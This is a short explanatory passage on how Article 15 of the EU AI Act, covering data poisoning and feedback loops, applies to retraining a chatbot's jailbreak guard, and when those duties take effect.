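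Article 15, which deals more directly with retraining, requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. If a system keeps learning in use, they must also reduce the risk that its biased outputs influence its later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. A detector that trains on its own labels could create such a loop. The rule on data poisoning is more relevant to an outsider's poisoned jailbreak, because the jailbreak isn't an output of the system.

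These duties will apply from December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Spam filters, malware scanners and jailbreak guards aren't normally high-risk. A chatbot company could therefore retrain its jailbreak guard on strangers' prompts without recording who sent them and still comply with both articles, unless the guard is part of a high-risk system.
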